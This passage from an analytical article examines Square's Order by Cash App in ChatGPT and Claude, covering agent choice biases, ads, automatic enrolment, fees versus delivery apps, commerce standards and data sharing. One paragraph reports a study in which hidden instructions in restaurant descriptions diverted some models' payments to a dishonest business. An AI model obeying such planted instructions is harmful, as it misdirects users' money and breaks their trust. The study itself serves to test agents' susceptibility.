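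A longer list of restaurants did not help either. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable restaurants, whose offers sometimes arrive first.

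In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) showed AI agents screenshots of a mock online shop, asked them to pick a product, and estimated how much a product's position, badges, price and other attributes affected the choice. In some runs, they told the agents to ignore position, or to ignore it and put price first. These instructions made price matter much more, but position still had an economically meaningful effect.

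The two studies differ on position, perhaps because one had models pick a product from a picture of a page, while the Microsoft test had them read a short list of names and descriptions. Order by Cash App returns its search results as text, which is closer to the Microsoft test, so a strong model may well treat two cafés fairly evenly wherever they appear on the list.

The first-offer effect is less likely to appear in Square's system because one server replies for all the restaurants, rather than each having an agent that competes to send the first offer. Something similar could happen if Claude opened one café's menu, found a suitable latte and never looked at the other café's menu. But Order by Cash App can fetch several menus at once, and the diner can ask for another option, whereas in the simulation nobody checked the agent's choice before it paid.

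The simulation's invented restaurants also have no reviews, regulars or mentions in local newspapers, so it doesn't test how a model weighs reputation. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may compare offers more carefully. I would not use the percentages to predict orders for a real café.

The studies do give the two owners a reason to care about small biases. Human customers have different habits and tastes, so they tend to split between two similar cafés. If thousands of people ask the same AI model, the model's slight but consistent preference could send most of them to the same café.

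The owners might also be tempted to write descriptions designed to sway the assistant. Bansal and colleagues tested business descriptions with fake awards, invented popularity, warnings about food poisoning at competitors and hidden instructions to the AI agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of them. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more susceptible, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The assistant also receives a restaurant's description in Order by Cash App as text, so Block has a reason to check what sellers write there.

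### A restaurant that uses another payment company

A restaurant that takes payments through one of Square's competitors can't appear in Order by Cash App, but ChatGPT and Claude can still recommend it. ChatGPT can read the restaurant's website, quote its Yelp reviews and perhaps offer a reservation. When a diner asks where to eat, the restaurant competes on the same terms as a Square restaurant, unless the diner has installed Order by Cash App and ChatGPT uses the app to answer.

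A restaurant may also be able to take orders through ChatGPT. In October 2025, *Restaurant delivery is coming to ChatGPT* in Restaurant Business reported that DoorDash and Uber Eats were building apps for the assistant. Uber Eats said ChatGPT would detect when someone wanted to order from Uber Eats, then show nearby restaurants and their menus. Restaurant Business asked how ChatGPT would prioritise restaurants and delivery apps, but neither OpenAI nor the delivery companies immediately answered.

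This leaves Square restaurants with a narrower advantage than the marketing implies. Order by Cash App searches only Square's sellers, so it leaves out nearby restaurants that use a different point-of-sale system. That helps each Square restaurant in the results, but it also gives diners a reason to prefer a service with more choice.

### Ads and paid placement

Businesses can now pay to appear next to ChatGPT's answers. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening a tool that would let American businesses buy ads themselves, without going through a large agency. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using ChatGPT ads, which were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

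Restaurants are plausible customers for ChatGPT ads. Gehan reported in *OpenAI Targets Smaller Advertisers With New ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI executives had called small local businesses, such as car washes and dry cleaners, a priority.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. In OpenAI's example, someone researching recipes may see an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. Presumably, someone asking about lunch could see an ad for a restaurant. People on the Plus and Pro plans don't see ads, and those on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages.

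A restaurant can buy an ad beside a recommendation, but there is no public evidence that it can buy the recommendation. The assurance that it cannot comes from OpenAI, which earns money from the ads, and restaurant owners have no way to check it. PPC Land noted that neither OpenAI nor Yelp has said whether paid participation will eventually affect which restaurants appear first. Yelp also has not disclosed whether its place in ChatGPT's booking feature involves payment.

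OpenAI's rules also ban ads inside plugins. That should stop Block from selling sponsored spots in Order by Cash App's results, at least in ChatGPT. Anthropic says it takes no payment to recommend a connected app, and that Claude has no ads, sponsored rankings or paid placements.

### Enrolling restaurants without asking

Digital Commerce 360 quoted Square as saying that eligible sellers "are opted in", a slightly odd phrase because Square did this on their behalf.

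There is a good case for enrolling restaurants by default. The owner of a small café is often also its manager and weekend barista, and many such owners would never get round to joining a new ordering channel, even if they would welcome the orders. An opt-in scheme would favour businesses with digital staff, such as Partners Coffee. It would also give diners few restaurants to choose from at the start, which might put them off trying the service again. Owners who object can switch the channel off in the Dashboard, under Online Channels, then AI assistants.

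But an owner who does nothing has not necessarily agreed. Some will not have read the email, and others may not know what an AI assistant would do with their menu. Square's product page explains where to find the switch but does not mention notifying each seller before the channel opens. An owner could first learn of the channel from a label on an order during the morning rush.

Square has handled Google differently. According to its help page on ordering profiles, a profile is connected to Order with Google, and the seller can turn this off. For orders through Ask Maps, however, the instructions on the product page are to connect a Google Business Profile and enable Order with Google. Connecting the Business Profile, at least, requires the owner to act, so Square can ask sellers to take a deliberate step, even if that means a smaller launch.

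The argument resembles an older one about delivery apps. Around 2020, several of them listed restaurants without their consent, sometimes with old menus or wrong prices. Diners blamed the restaurant when the food arrived cold or the dish no longer existed. California responded with the Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020, which bars delivery platforms from arranging delivery from a restaurant without an agreement expressly authorising them to take its orders. Other states passed similar laws.

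Square is in a much stronger position than those apps. The restaurants already have a contract with Square and have switched on online ordering, so they expect orders from strangers. They set the menu and prices, and orders arrive through their own system. Most of the harm in the delivery cases came from companies acting for restaurants they had no relationship with.

The contract doesn't settle everything, though, because an owner who agrees to take orders on a web page might reasonably refuse to have an AI model describe their food. Whether Square's general terms would count as express authorisation under a law like California's is a question for a lawyer. I think automatic enrolment is defensible on grounds of fairness if Square tells each owner plainly and in advance, because the new channel is close to one they chose and leaving is easy.

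Switching the channel off only stops orders through Square's service. ChatGPT can still find the restaurant's website, summarise its reviews and give incorrect opening hours. Owners have no single setting that keeps a restaurant out of AI answers altogether.

Few restaurant owners seem to have commented publicly on the enrolment. The closest reaction is *Opt Out of AI Updates*, a complaint on Square's community forum that appears to predate the launch. A writer who sells ebooks through Square worried that AI features would use the books as training material. According to the writer, a Square representative replied that there was "no off switch" and that sellers simply didn't have to use the features. Restaurants, by contrast, do have a switch for AI assistants. The complaint concerns different products and a different kind of business, so it can't show what restaurants think of the July launch,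 but it does show that some sellers want to be asked before Square connects their work to AI.

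## What "no extra marketplace commission" covers

Square enrolled restaurants without asking them, which is easier to defend if the new channel costs them nothing extra. Square's FAQ is more exact about fees than its press release. Square bills orders from AI assistants at the seller's existing online processing rate and charges no platform fee for letting the assistants find the seller.

A restaurant therefore pays Square the same fee for a $30 order from ChatGPT as for one from its own Square ordering page, which is $1.29 on Square's free plan. At the counter, the same plan charges 2.6% plus 15¢, or 93¢ on $30. The press release's "zero added cost" is accurate if the order would have come in online anyway, but the restaurant pays 36¢ more if a regular places that $30 order through Claude instead of at the counter.

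The promise also covers only Square's own charges, so courier fees on delivery orders and charges from other companies could still apply.

### Charges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cash App

OpenAI has charged businesses for sales in ChatGPT before. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) described Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button that let people pay for products inside the chat. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee, which OpenAI said did not affect its product results. *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the fee for merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, was 4% of each sale from late January. Forrester, which confirmed the figure with OpenAI, noted in *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* that Shopify already charged these merchants its own fees.

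OpenAI later withdrew Instant Checkout. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, checkout moved to merchants' own apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites. Order by Cash App most likely sends diners to a web page to pay, so OpenAI doesn't handle the payment and can't take a percentage of it.

Anthropic's directory entry for Order by Cash App lists no charge to the restaurant or the diner. A Cash App account is free to open and keep, and diners can pay by card without one. Square, OpenAI and Anthropic probably add no charge to orders today, but only Square has made restaurants a promise about fees, and that promise doesn't bind the other two.

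### What Square and the delivery apps charge

Square's online rate depends on the plan. DoorDash and Uber Eats, the two delivery apps compared here, each have three tiers. The Uber Eats rates come from the company's *Flexible pricing and fees to help you reach your goals*.

| Plan | Pickup | Delivery | What the charge includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Free | 3.3% + 30¢ | 3.3% + 30¢ | Payment processing only |
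| Square Plus and Premium | 2.9% + 30¢ | 2.9% + 30¢ | Payment processing only |
| DoorDash Basic | 6% | 15% | Payment processing and, for delivery, the courier |
| DoorDash Plus | 6% | 25% | The same |
| DoorDash Premier | 6% | 30% | The same |
| Uber Eats Lite | 7% or 10% | 20% | The same |
| Uber Eats Plus | 7% or 10% | 25%, or 30% for Uber One members | The same |
| Uber Eats Premium | 7% or 10% | 30% | The same |

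Uber Eats charges the lower pickup rate if the restaurant proves that its prices in the app match those in the store. DoorDash also requires matching prices for its 6% rate.

Restaurants on the more expensive tiers are mostly paying for visibility. On Uber Eats Lite, a restaurant appears only when a customer searches for it by name, according to Restaurant Dive. The higher tiers show the restaurant to more customers and charge them lower delivery fees.

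Square's cheaper online rate requires a Plus subscription, which costs $49 a month and saves 0.4 percentage points on online orders, according to NerdWallet's *Square Fees*. A restaurant would need $12,250 a month in online sales for that saving alone to cover the subscription, though Plus also has other features and a slightly lower rate at the counter. Sellers that process more than $250,000 a year can ask Square for a custom rate.

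### A $30 pickup order

Let *S* be the value of the order, *p* Square's percentage rate and *f* its fixed fee. With Square, the restaurant keeps

*S − (pS + f)*

With a delivery app whose commission *c* includes payment processing, it keeps

*S − cS*

For a $30 pickup order, leaving out tax and tip, the results are:

- Square Free: $30 − ($0.99 + $0.30) = $28.71
- Square Plus or Premium: $30 − ($0.87 + $0.30) = $28.83
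- DoorDash: $30 − $1.80 = $28.20
- Uber Eats at the 7% rate: $30 − $2.10 = $27.90
- Uber Eats at the 10% rate: $30 − $3.00 = $27.00

On the free plan, the restaurant keeps only 51¢ more with Square than with DoorDash. The difference would have been $3.21 before DoorDash cut its pickup rate from 15% to 6%.

Square can cost more than DoorDash on small orders because its fixed 30¢ fee is a large share of the price. The two charge the same on an $11.11 order. On an $8 latte and croissant, Square Free charges 56¢ and DoorDash charges 48¢. Many coffee orders are this small, so a café like Partners Coffee may save nothing on pickup.

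Tax and tips narrow the gap further because Square charges its percentage on the whole transaction, including tax and tip, while DoorDash charges its commission on the subtotal. If the $30 order also has $2.40 in tax and a $4.50 tip, Square Free's fee rises to $1.52, and its advantage over DoorDash falls to 28¢. At the same tax and tip rates, the two charges are equal on a subtotal of about $15.50.

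Grubhub charges for processing separately, so its formula is *S − cS − (pS + f)*. Its cheapest tier charges a 5% marketing commission and no additional pickup fee, according to Food On Demand's *How the Uber Eats fees stack up against 3PD competitors*. If Grubhub's processing fee matched Square Free's, the restaurant would keep $27.21.

### The same order, delivered

Delivery apps charge much more for delivered orders than Square's processing fee, but they also supply the courier, which Square's fee doesn't cover. A restaurant can deliver with its own staff or have Square arrange a courier from another company, including DoorDash and Uber.

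Square's *On-Demand Delivery Pricing Policy* lists DoorDash's courier fee as $6.99 for up to five miles in most of the country, $8.99 in California and $9.98 in New York City. Each additional mile costs $1, up to ten miles. Uber's fee outside California is $4.20 plus 75¢ per kilometre. The restaurant can charge the courier's fee to the diner or pay it itself, and this choice matters more than the processing rate.

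| Plan and who pays the courier | Restaurant keeps from $30 |
|---|---|
| Square Free, diner pays $6.99 | $28.71 |
| DoorDash Basic | $25.50 |
| Uber Eats Lite | $24.00 |
| DoorDash Plus, or Uber Eats Plus for a non-member | $22.50 |
| Square Free, restaurant pays $6.99 | $21.72 |
| DoorDash Premier or Uber Eats Premium | $21.00 |

If the diner pays for the courier, Square is far cheaper for the restaurant. The diner's fee may go through the same card payment as the food, in which case Square would presumably take 3.3% of it too, or another 23¢. If the restaurant pays the courier, it keeps less than it would on most of the delivery apps' tiers. In New York City it would keep $18.73, less than on any tier in the table, although local rules can change what the apps charge.

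The courier's fee stays the same for a larger order at the same distance, while a commission grows with the bill. On a $60 order outside California and New York City, a restaurant on Square Free that pays the courier keeps $50.73, compared with $45 on DoorDash Plus and $51 on DoorDash Basic. A pizzeria that mostly gets family-sized orders could reasonably offer free delivery through Square, but a sandwich shop with $15 orders probably could not.

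Which app costs the diner less depends on each app's fees. A diner who pays the $6.99 courier fee spends $36.99 on the $30 order before tax and tip. Uber Eats also charges diners a delivery fee, which varies with their location and the number of couriers available. Some restaurants set higher prices in delivery apps to recover the commission. At a 25% commission, a restaurant has to charge $40 to keep $30. If it charges its normal price through Square, the diner gets the saving, and the restaurant earns about the same as it would from the delivery app order.

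### What the diner would have done instead

An order through ChatGPT saves a restaurant money only if it replaces one that would have cost the restaurant more in fees. If the diner would otherwise have used the restaurant's own Square ordering page, the restaurant saves nothing, because it pays Square the same rate either way.

DoorDash and Uber Eats also sell direct ordering without a marketplace commission. DoorDash charges restaurants only for payment processing on orders through its Online Ordering product. Uber Eats' Webshop, an ordering site that the restaurant controls, costs 2.5% plus 29¢, or $1.04 on a $30 order, which is less than Square Free. These products are more similar to Square Online Ordering than the marketplaces are, because the restaurant has to bring in most of the customers itself.

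The largest gain comes from a diner who would not otherwise have ordered. Suppose a restaurant gets 100 pickup orders of $30 through AI assistants in a month, and spends $10 on the ingredients and packaging for each. It is on Square Free, and the numbers are invented:

- 20 orders replace DoorDash pickup orders. The restaurant saves $10.20 in total.
- 50 replace orders on its own Square page. It saves nothing.
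- 10 replace orders at the counter. It loses $3.60.
- 20 come from diners who would have eaten elsewhere. It gains $374.20 before labour.

Almost all of the gain comes from the 20 new orders. Without them, the restaurant would be $6.60 better off.

DoorDash defends its commissions with the same reasoning. It tells restaurants that many of its orders are extra, so the right comparison is often with "no order at all". A new delivery order on DoorDash Plus would leave $12.50 after commission and the same $10 in costs. That is less than the $18.71 from a new pickup order through Square, but still worth having. A restaurant would earn more from 20 such DoorDash orders than from five ChatGPT orders.

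DoorDash supports its case with examples of restaurants where 44% and 64% of DoorDash orders came from new customers. It picked these success stories for a sales page, and some of the new customers might have found the restaurants anyway. Similarly, owners can't tell from the source labels in Square's reports what a diner would have done without an AI assistant.

### What Block gains

Block earns the processing fee on each order without paying couriers, but part of the fee goes to card networks and banks. PYMNTS's *Block Targets Traditional Card Users With Expanded Rewards Program* puts card fees at up to 3%. At 3%, card fees on a $30 order would take 90¢ of the $1.29 processing fee, leaving Block 39¢ before its other costs.

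Block can probably keep more of the seller's fee when a diner pays from a Cash App balance. Square's *Payments pricing* lists the same seller rate for Cash App Pay as for cards, but if the money is already in the diner's balance, Block presumably owes the card networks little or nothing and can keep most of the fee. The service also puts the Cash App name in ChatGPT and Claude, where people who have never used Cash App might see it.

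Another part of the plan is Neighborhoods, Block's loyalty programme. Pizzolato (2026), in *How Block added 30,000 merchants to its new network*, traced it to Dorsey's plan, first outlined in 2024, to bring Cash App and Square together. This is meant to create a network effect, in which more restaurants make Cash App more useful to diners and more diners make Square more useful to restaurants. AI ordering could bring in more of both, even if Block earns little from each order.

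Neighborhoods also gives Block data. Square's *Neighborhoods on Cash App Seller Terms and Conditions* let Block use the names, contact details, payment methods and order histories of customers who join. Block can also combine data from different restaurants to target promotions, which can feature other restaurants in the programme. The terms apply to restaurants in Neighborhoods, so an AI order alone does not give Block these rights. But eligible restaurants can be in both Neighborhoods and the AI ordering programme without having signed up for either.

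### Why the 1% rate does not apply

Neighborhoods has its own processing rate of 1% with no fixed fee, so a $30 order costs the restaurant 30¢ to process. That is less than a quarter of what Square Free charges for an AI order. Since the service in ChatGPT and Claude is called Order by Cash App, an owner might expect to pay 1% there too.

According to Square's *Understand Neighborhoods fees and payments*, however, only orders placed directly in Cash App qualify. Orders on the restaurant's web page are charged the standard online rate, even if the diner pays with Cash App. Square also bills AI orders at the standard rate. If a regular switches from ordering in Cash App to ordering through Claude, a restaurant on Square Free would therefore pay an extra 99¢ on a $30 order.

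The lower rate gives restaurants a reason to steer customers to Cash App, where Block has the most control over how they pay. Diners have a reason to use it too, because those who follow a participating business earn Local Cash, a reward worth 10% of each qualifying order, up to $10 per order, according to Square's *Neighborhoods*.

### Will it stay free?

Delivery apps give owners a reason to be suspicious of a channel that starts out free. DoorDash and Uber Eats offer new restaurants on some tiers a commission of 0% for their first 30 days, then charge up to 30%. They say so in advance, whereas Square has announced no end date and no later price. The argument that Square's channel will eventually cost more has four premises:

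1. Enough diners order through AI assistants that a restaurant would miss the business if it left.
2. At least one company controls access to those diners and is able to charge for it.
3. That company would gain more from charging than it would lose as restaurants left.
4. No contract or promise prevents it from charging.

It is too early to know whether restaurants will come to rely on these orders. Access to them depends on Block, which runs the ordering service, and on OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide when their assistants use it.

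The main dispute is whether charging a commission would be profitable. Uber Eats shows that a company can raise its fees once restaurants rely on it. In March 2026 it increased the commission on its cheapest delivery tier from 15% to 20% and the standard pickup fee from 6% to 7%, citing higher operating costs. The tiers dated from 2021, and by 2026 many restaurants had regular customers on the app they would have been reluctant to lose.

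However, Square already earns money on every payment. A new commission might bring in a little more per order, but some restaurants would switch the channel off, and Block would lose the processing fees on those orders and a reason for people to use Cash App. The commission would also remove the main advantage Square advertises over delivery apps.

This is a good reason to doubt that Square will add a commission soon, but it doesn't rule one out. Uber Eats also earned money on every order and still raised its rates, though it had to pay couriers. Square can also charge more without adding a commission. The online rate on its free plan used to be 2.9% plus 30¢, according to NerdWallet, and is now 3.3% plus 30¢, which adds 12¢ to the fee on a $30 order. Square promised to bill AI orders at the seller's existing online rate, so it could raise that rate for all online orders without breaking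 that promise.

The terms for Neighborhoods give Block even more freedom to change fees. Discounted fees "are not guaranteed", and Block can change or end them at any time, with reasonable notice of an increase. The terms also made restaurants responsible for the cost of Local Cash from 15 March 2026, after an introductory period, but Square's current page for the programme says that Cash App pays for it. Block apparently decided that keeping restaurants in the network was worth the expense, at least for now.

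Other charges have fallen too. DoorDash more than halved its pickup commission, and an older Square FAQ lists a $1.50 dispatch fee for each courier delivery, which is missing from the March 2026 price list. Fees don't have to rise when a channel succeeds, especially if restaurants have alternatives.

OpenAI, however, receives none of Square's processing revenue, so that revenue gives it no reason to keep orders free. If OpenAI again charged 4% and the restaurant had to pay, the fee on a $30 order would be $1.20. After Square's $1.29 fee as well, the restaurant would keep $27.51, less than it keeps from a DoorDash pickup order. OpenAI would first need a way to collect the money, such as bringing back payments inside ChatGPT or charging for each diner it sends to a checkout page. It could also leave orders free and earn money from restaurants through ads.

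Square is therefore more likely to raise its ordinary online rate than an AI company is to add a fee, but the added fee would be a more serious risk to the price. Shopify merchants had to opt in before OpenAI could charge them the 4% fee. Square's restaurants are already enrolled, so they would need clear notice before any similar fee began.

### Bites, a commission-free rival

Bites, an ordering company that started in California, offered restaurants commission-free orders from ChatGPT before Square did. Horecatrends' *Bites launches on ChatGPT* (2026) reported on the launch in April. Bites also promises diners the same prices as in the store, with no marketplace service fee. A diner can ask for "breakfast in San Jose," find a restaurant and check out, all in the conversation.

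Bites works through partnerships with POS companies, while Order by Cash App includes only restaurants that use Square. With enough partners, Bites could offer diners a wider choice. Square can get started more easily because its restaurants already have their menus, payments and online ordering in one system, and Square can enrol them itself.

Square can afford to charge no commission because it collects a processing fee and Block has a wider interest in Cash App. Bites did not explain in its announcement how it makes money. It might charge the POS companies or share their processing revenue, but if it relies on investors for now, it will eventually have to charge someone. An owner considering Bites for its price would need to know who processes the payment and what the restaurant would keep from a $30 order.

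## One connection to many AI assistants

In its July press release, Square said it was building "the connective layer" between its sellers and AI assistants. A restaurant keeps its menu, prices and hours in Square, and Square passes them on to every assistant it has connected to. Square also builds the link to each new assistant. eCommerceNews US read this as a sign that Square wants to be an intermediary between merchants and a growing list of AI platforms.

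Square already sells restaurants the same idea for older channels. It promises "Edit menus once. Update every channel," where the channels are tills, kiosks, online ordering and delivery apps.

### Why an intermediary saves work

If *n* restaurants connect separately to *m* AI assistants to take orders, they need up to *n × m* links. Connecting through Square reduces this to *n + m*, because each restaurant connects once to Square and Square connects once to each assistant.

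Connecting 1,000 restaurants directly to 4 assistants would take 4,000 links. Connecting them through Square would take 1,004, one per restaurant and one per assistant. Adding a fifth assistant would take 1,000 more links without Square, but only one more with it.

A café needs one link instead of four, and each link can be a lot of work. Gharib wrote in *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* that supporting a new AI agent can take a business up to six months. The business has to run a server, follow each agent's catalogue format and connect all this to its own ordering system. Gharib works at Stripe, a payments company that sells a way to avoid this work, so the estimate may be high. But even a few weeks of programming would be too much for most cafés.

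Square's work may not grow in proportion to the number of assistants. Claude and goose can both connect to Block's ordering server because it uses MCP. But Block still has to submit a listing to each assistant's company and keep up with that company's rules.

### What each connection does so far

The arithmetic counts every link as equal, but Square's connections do quite different things. This is how they stood in late November 2026:

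| Platform | State | What a customer can do | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | Live since July | Find restaurants, read menus and start an order | An active online ordering profile |
| Google's Ask Maps | In the US since August | The same, inside Google Maps | The profile, a Google Business Profile and Order with Google |
| Apple Maps, Siri and Wallet | Announced in September | See business details and follow links to order | A physical location in one of eight countries |
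| Amazon's Alexa+ | In progress in July, not on Square's current list | Book beauty and wellness appointments, according to Amazon | Not published for restaurants |

Ask Maps offers the most complete ordering experience of the recent additions. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) gives the example of someone leaving the office who asks for spicy pad kee mao to pick up on the way home. Ask Maps looks for open restaurants along the route that serve the dish. Once the person picks one, it puts the dish in a cart for them to review. Square says the diner checks out with Order by Cash App.

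Google Maps could also solve a problem Square has in ChatGPT and Claude, where diners have to add Order by Cash App before they can use it. In Ask Maps, diners choose Order by Cash App from a restaurant's pickup and delivery options, and Square's instructions include no installation step. Google Maps has 2 billion monthly users, according to Food On Demand (2026), though food ordering in Ask Maps is available only in the United States.

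To use the Google connection, a restaurant owner needs a Google Business Profile, the listing that controls what Google shows about a business, and Order with Google, which adds an ordering button to that listing. Square advertised the connection as needing "no added setup", which is true only for restaurants that already have both.

The Australian edition of Square's *Set up Order with Google for your website* lists more steps. The seller has to publish a website that accepts orders, offer pickup or local delivery, and make the site its preferred link on Google. Square then turns the feature on automatically for sellers with one site, but sellers with several have to match each location to a site manually. The American steps may differ, but a café that has never claimed its Google listing will have some setup to do.

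Square's connection to Apple is mostly for listings. Apple (2026) introduced Apple Business in March as a platform for managing a company's devices, email and presence in Apple's apps. Fast Casual's *Square integrates Apple Business to boost restaurant visibility on Apple Maps* (2026) reported that Square now sends sellers' hours, addresses and phone numbers to Apple. Sellers can add links for menus, online ordering, pickup and delivery. The report does not describe anyone ordering a meal through Siri.

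Accurate listings are useful even without ordering. In Square's press release, Christopher Tompkins, founder of Broad Street Oyster Co., said that keeping every listing accurate for six locations and a changing menu had been "a constant chore", and that the single dashboard saves the company meaningful time each week. Square chose the quotation, but it describes a more specific benefit than anything Partners Coffee has said about AI orders.

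Restaurant ordering is least certain on Alexa+, Amazon's conversational assistant. In July, Square said it was working with Amazon to bring "sellers" into Alexa+, but did not say which kinds. PYMNTS's *Alexa+ Now Integrated With Square, Expedia and Yelp* quoted Amazon's description of an integration for finding spas, salons and barbershops and booking appointments. It did not mention food. Square names ChatGPT, Claude and Ask Maps on its product page, but not Alexa+.

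Square's claim is therefore fairly accurate for the menu and opening hours, which restaurants can maintain in one place, but less accurate for orders, because each platform sets its own conditions and some only send customers to a link.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

A shared standard can save the same work as an intermediary without requiring a single company in the middle. If every restaurant and every assistant follows the same rules, each needs to write its software only once, which again makes *n + m* pieces of work.

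Google launched one such standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), in January 2026. According to PPC Land, Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. In a presentation that autumn, *Universal Commerce Protocol*, Handa (2026) argued that custom connections "do not scale" because every business has its own systems and rules.

MCP sets out how an assistant calls a tool. UCP sets out what shopping tools should do and what information they should exchange, and its messages can travel over MCP. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's documentation, a business and an assistant work out what they can do together as follows:

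1. The business publishes a profile at a standard address on its website. The profile lists the functions it supports, such as catalogue search, carts, checkout and order updates, along with the ways it can accept payment.
2. The assistant includes a link to its own profile with each request.
3. The business compares the two lists and keeps the functions that appear on both, in the latest version they share.
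4. It drops any extension whose main function is missing. Delivery options, for example, extend checkout, so they are no use to an assistant that can't check out.
5. The business includes the resulting list in every reply.

If a café supports search, checkout and discount codes, but an assistant supports only search and checkout, a diner can complete an order in the chat but can't use a discount code there. If the assistant later adds support for discount codes, the café doesn't need a new connection.

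For checkout, the assistant can build its own payment screen or display the business's. The business usually remains the "merchant of record", the party legally and financially responsible for the sale.

Restaurants need an addition to this standard because meals are harder to describe than products such as suitcases. UCP's food section is meant to handle customised dishes, current availability, tips and delivery instructions. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reported that a Food Technical Council began work on it in July, with Block, DoorDash, Google, Toast and Uber Eats as its initial members. At the end of August, the food specification had no announced date. Google offers a waitlist on its page for restaurants and promises the details "soon".

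Food ordering in Ask Maps started before the food standard was ready. Daniel wrote that Google would keep developing the feature as it and its partners worked on UCP for food. For now, Square's inclusion in Ask Maps is better evidence of a partnership with Google than of a working open standard.

### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol differs

OpenAI and Stripe had published a standard of their own, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in September 2025. It came out with Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, when a shopper pressed "Buy", ChatGPT sent the order details to the merchant, which could accept or decline the order. If the merchant accepted, it took payment through its usual provider and sent the goods.

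ACP started as a way to buy things in one assistant, though businesses also use it to share product details, prices and stock. UCP is broader and lets any business and any assistant compare what they support, from searching a catalogue to returning an item. A section of UCP for restaurants is also being prepared, whereas Stripe describes ACP in terms of retail products and shipping.

The two standards share some backers. Stripe joined UCP's Governing Council in April, and The Paypers reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce had joined Stripe as new members of UCP's Tech Council. But UCP's website does not list OpenAI or Anthropic among its developers or supporters. A finished food standard might help Square work with Google, but Square might still have to maintain a separate service for ChatGPT and Claude, the assistants it started with.

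Square has also joined the Agentic AI Foundation's working group on agentic commerce and the Web Payments Working Group at W3C, the main standards body for the web.

### Who learns what from an order

An order through an assistant involves at least three organisations, and each sees a different part of the order. The table applies when the diner pays on a web page, which seems the most likely method in ChatGPT and Claude.

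| Information | Restaurant | Block | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | No | Only what the assistant sends to the ordering service | Yes |
| Items in the cart | After the diner orders | Yes | Yes |
| Contact details entered at checkout | Probably | Yes | No |
| Card number | Square handles it for the restaurant | Yes | No |
| Whether the diner paid | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
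| Orders from other Square restaurants | Probably not | Yes, if it recognises the diner | Only those started in its own assistant |

OpenAI or Anthropic probably learns more than the restaurant does about why the diner chose the meal. If someone asks for a quiet place to discuss a divorce, the AI company receives that request, while the café sees only an order for two teas. But Claude gets little private data from Block. Anthropic says Claude can access only what the user could access in the connected service, and Order by Cash App apparently lets people browse without signing in.

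Block has the widest view of what people buy. Square (2026) says in its privacy notice for buyers that when it processes a payment, it collects the card details, the items and the time and place of the purchase on the seller's behalf. When people use Square's own features, such as digital receipts, it can also use their information for its own purposes, which may include recommending similar businesses, personalising their Cash App account or targeting advertising. It shares data with other parts of Block, including Cash App, and with advertising partners, although it says it does not sell personal information.

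The notice does not list Order by Cash App among the features it covers, so it is unclear which terms apply to an order from Claude. Cash App's own notice presumably covers diners who log in to Cash App at checkout. Cash App can hold much more information about its account holders, including their date of birth, identity documents and bank details, than guests give when they pay by card.

Restaurants can probably contact diners after an order, but partly through Square. Square tells sellers that orders through their own site give them customer information they can use for marketing, and it treats AI orders like other online orders. However, its privacy notice says that when someone has given Square contact details for a digital receipt, restaurants they visit later receive only a "masked" version. These restaurants can email the customer through Square, subject to the customer's preferences,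 but may not have the full address.

Restaurants in Neighborhoods can also send offers to people who follow them in Cash App, according to Restaurant Business' *Square launches a restaurant ordering network in Cash App*. The same article notes that restaurants do not own the customer data from DoorDash or Uber Eats orders. Square is more generous, but a list of Cash App followers is useful only inside Cash App.

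In Ask Maps, Google fills the AI company's role and may already know a good deal about the diner. It can consider saved places and dietary needs, and people can choose to connect their Gmail. Google assures restaurants on its UCP page that they will keep "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data, but that does not prevent Google from keeping its own record of what the diner asked for.

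### Stripe, Toast and other intermediaries

Stripe offers a service much like Square's, but mainly to retailers. A business using Stripe's Agentic Commerce Suite connects its product catalogue to Stripe and picks the AI agents it wants to sell through. Stripe sends the product details to those agents, helps with checkout and fraud checks, and passes the orders back to the business. The business remains the merchant of record and handles refunds and disputes.

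Stripe's customers, unlike Square's restaurants, choose each agent themselves, which gives them more control but also more work. The early customers Gharib named include Etsy, Coach and Ashley Furniture, which have far more technical staff than a neighbourhood café. In a later talk, *Agentic commerce under the hood*, Stripe acknowledged that selling through AI "still feels inaccessible" to many businesses.

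Stripe also limits what an AI agent can do with a customer's saved card by giving the agent a token instead of the card number. The token works for only one seller, up to a set amount and for a set time. Order by Cash App has less need for these limits as long as diners pay on a web page themselves.

Toast, which sells tills and software to restaurants, is a closer rival, and it added food ordering in Ask Maps on the same day as Square. Food On Demand reported that Toast's network has about 180,000 restaurant and retail locations, and that Toast planned a $5 credit for diners who ordered through Ask Maps. Kelly Esten, Toast's marketing chief, promised "no extra work required from our operators", almost the same pitch as Square's. Uber Eats was due to follow, with diners checking out in the Uber Eats app.

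Smaller systems can connect to Google too. BentoBox's *Tell your guests about Online Ordering on Google* explains that its restaurant service, part of the Clover brand, syncs menus, hours and closures with Google Search and Maps. Orders go into the restaurant's system at no additional cost. The older part of Square's Google connection is therefore not unique, though BentoBox does not mention Ask Maps.

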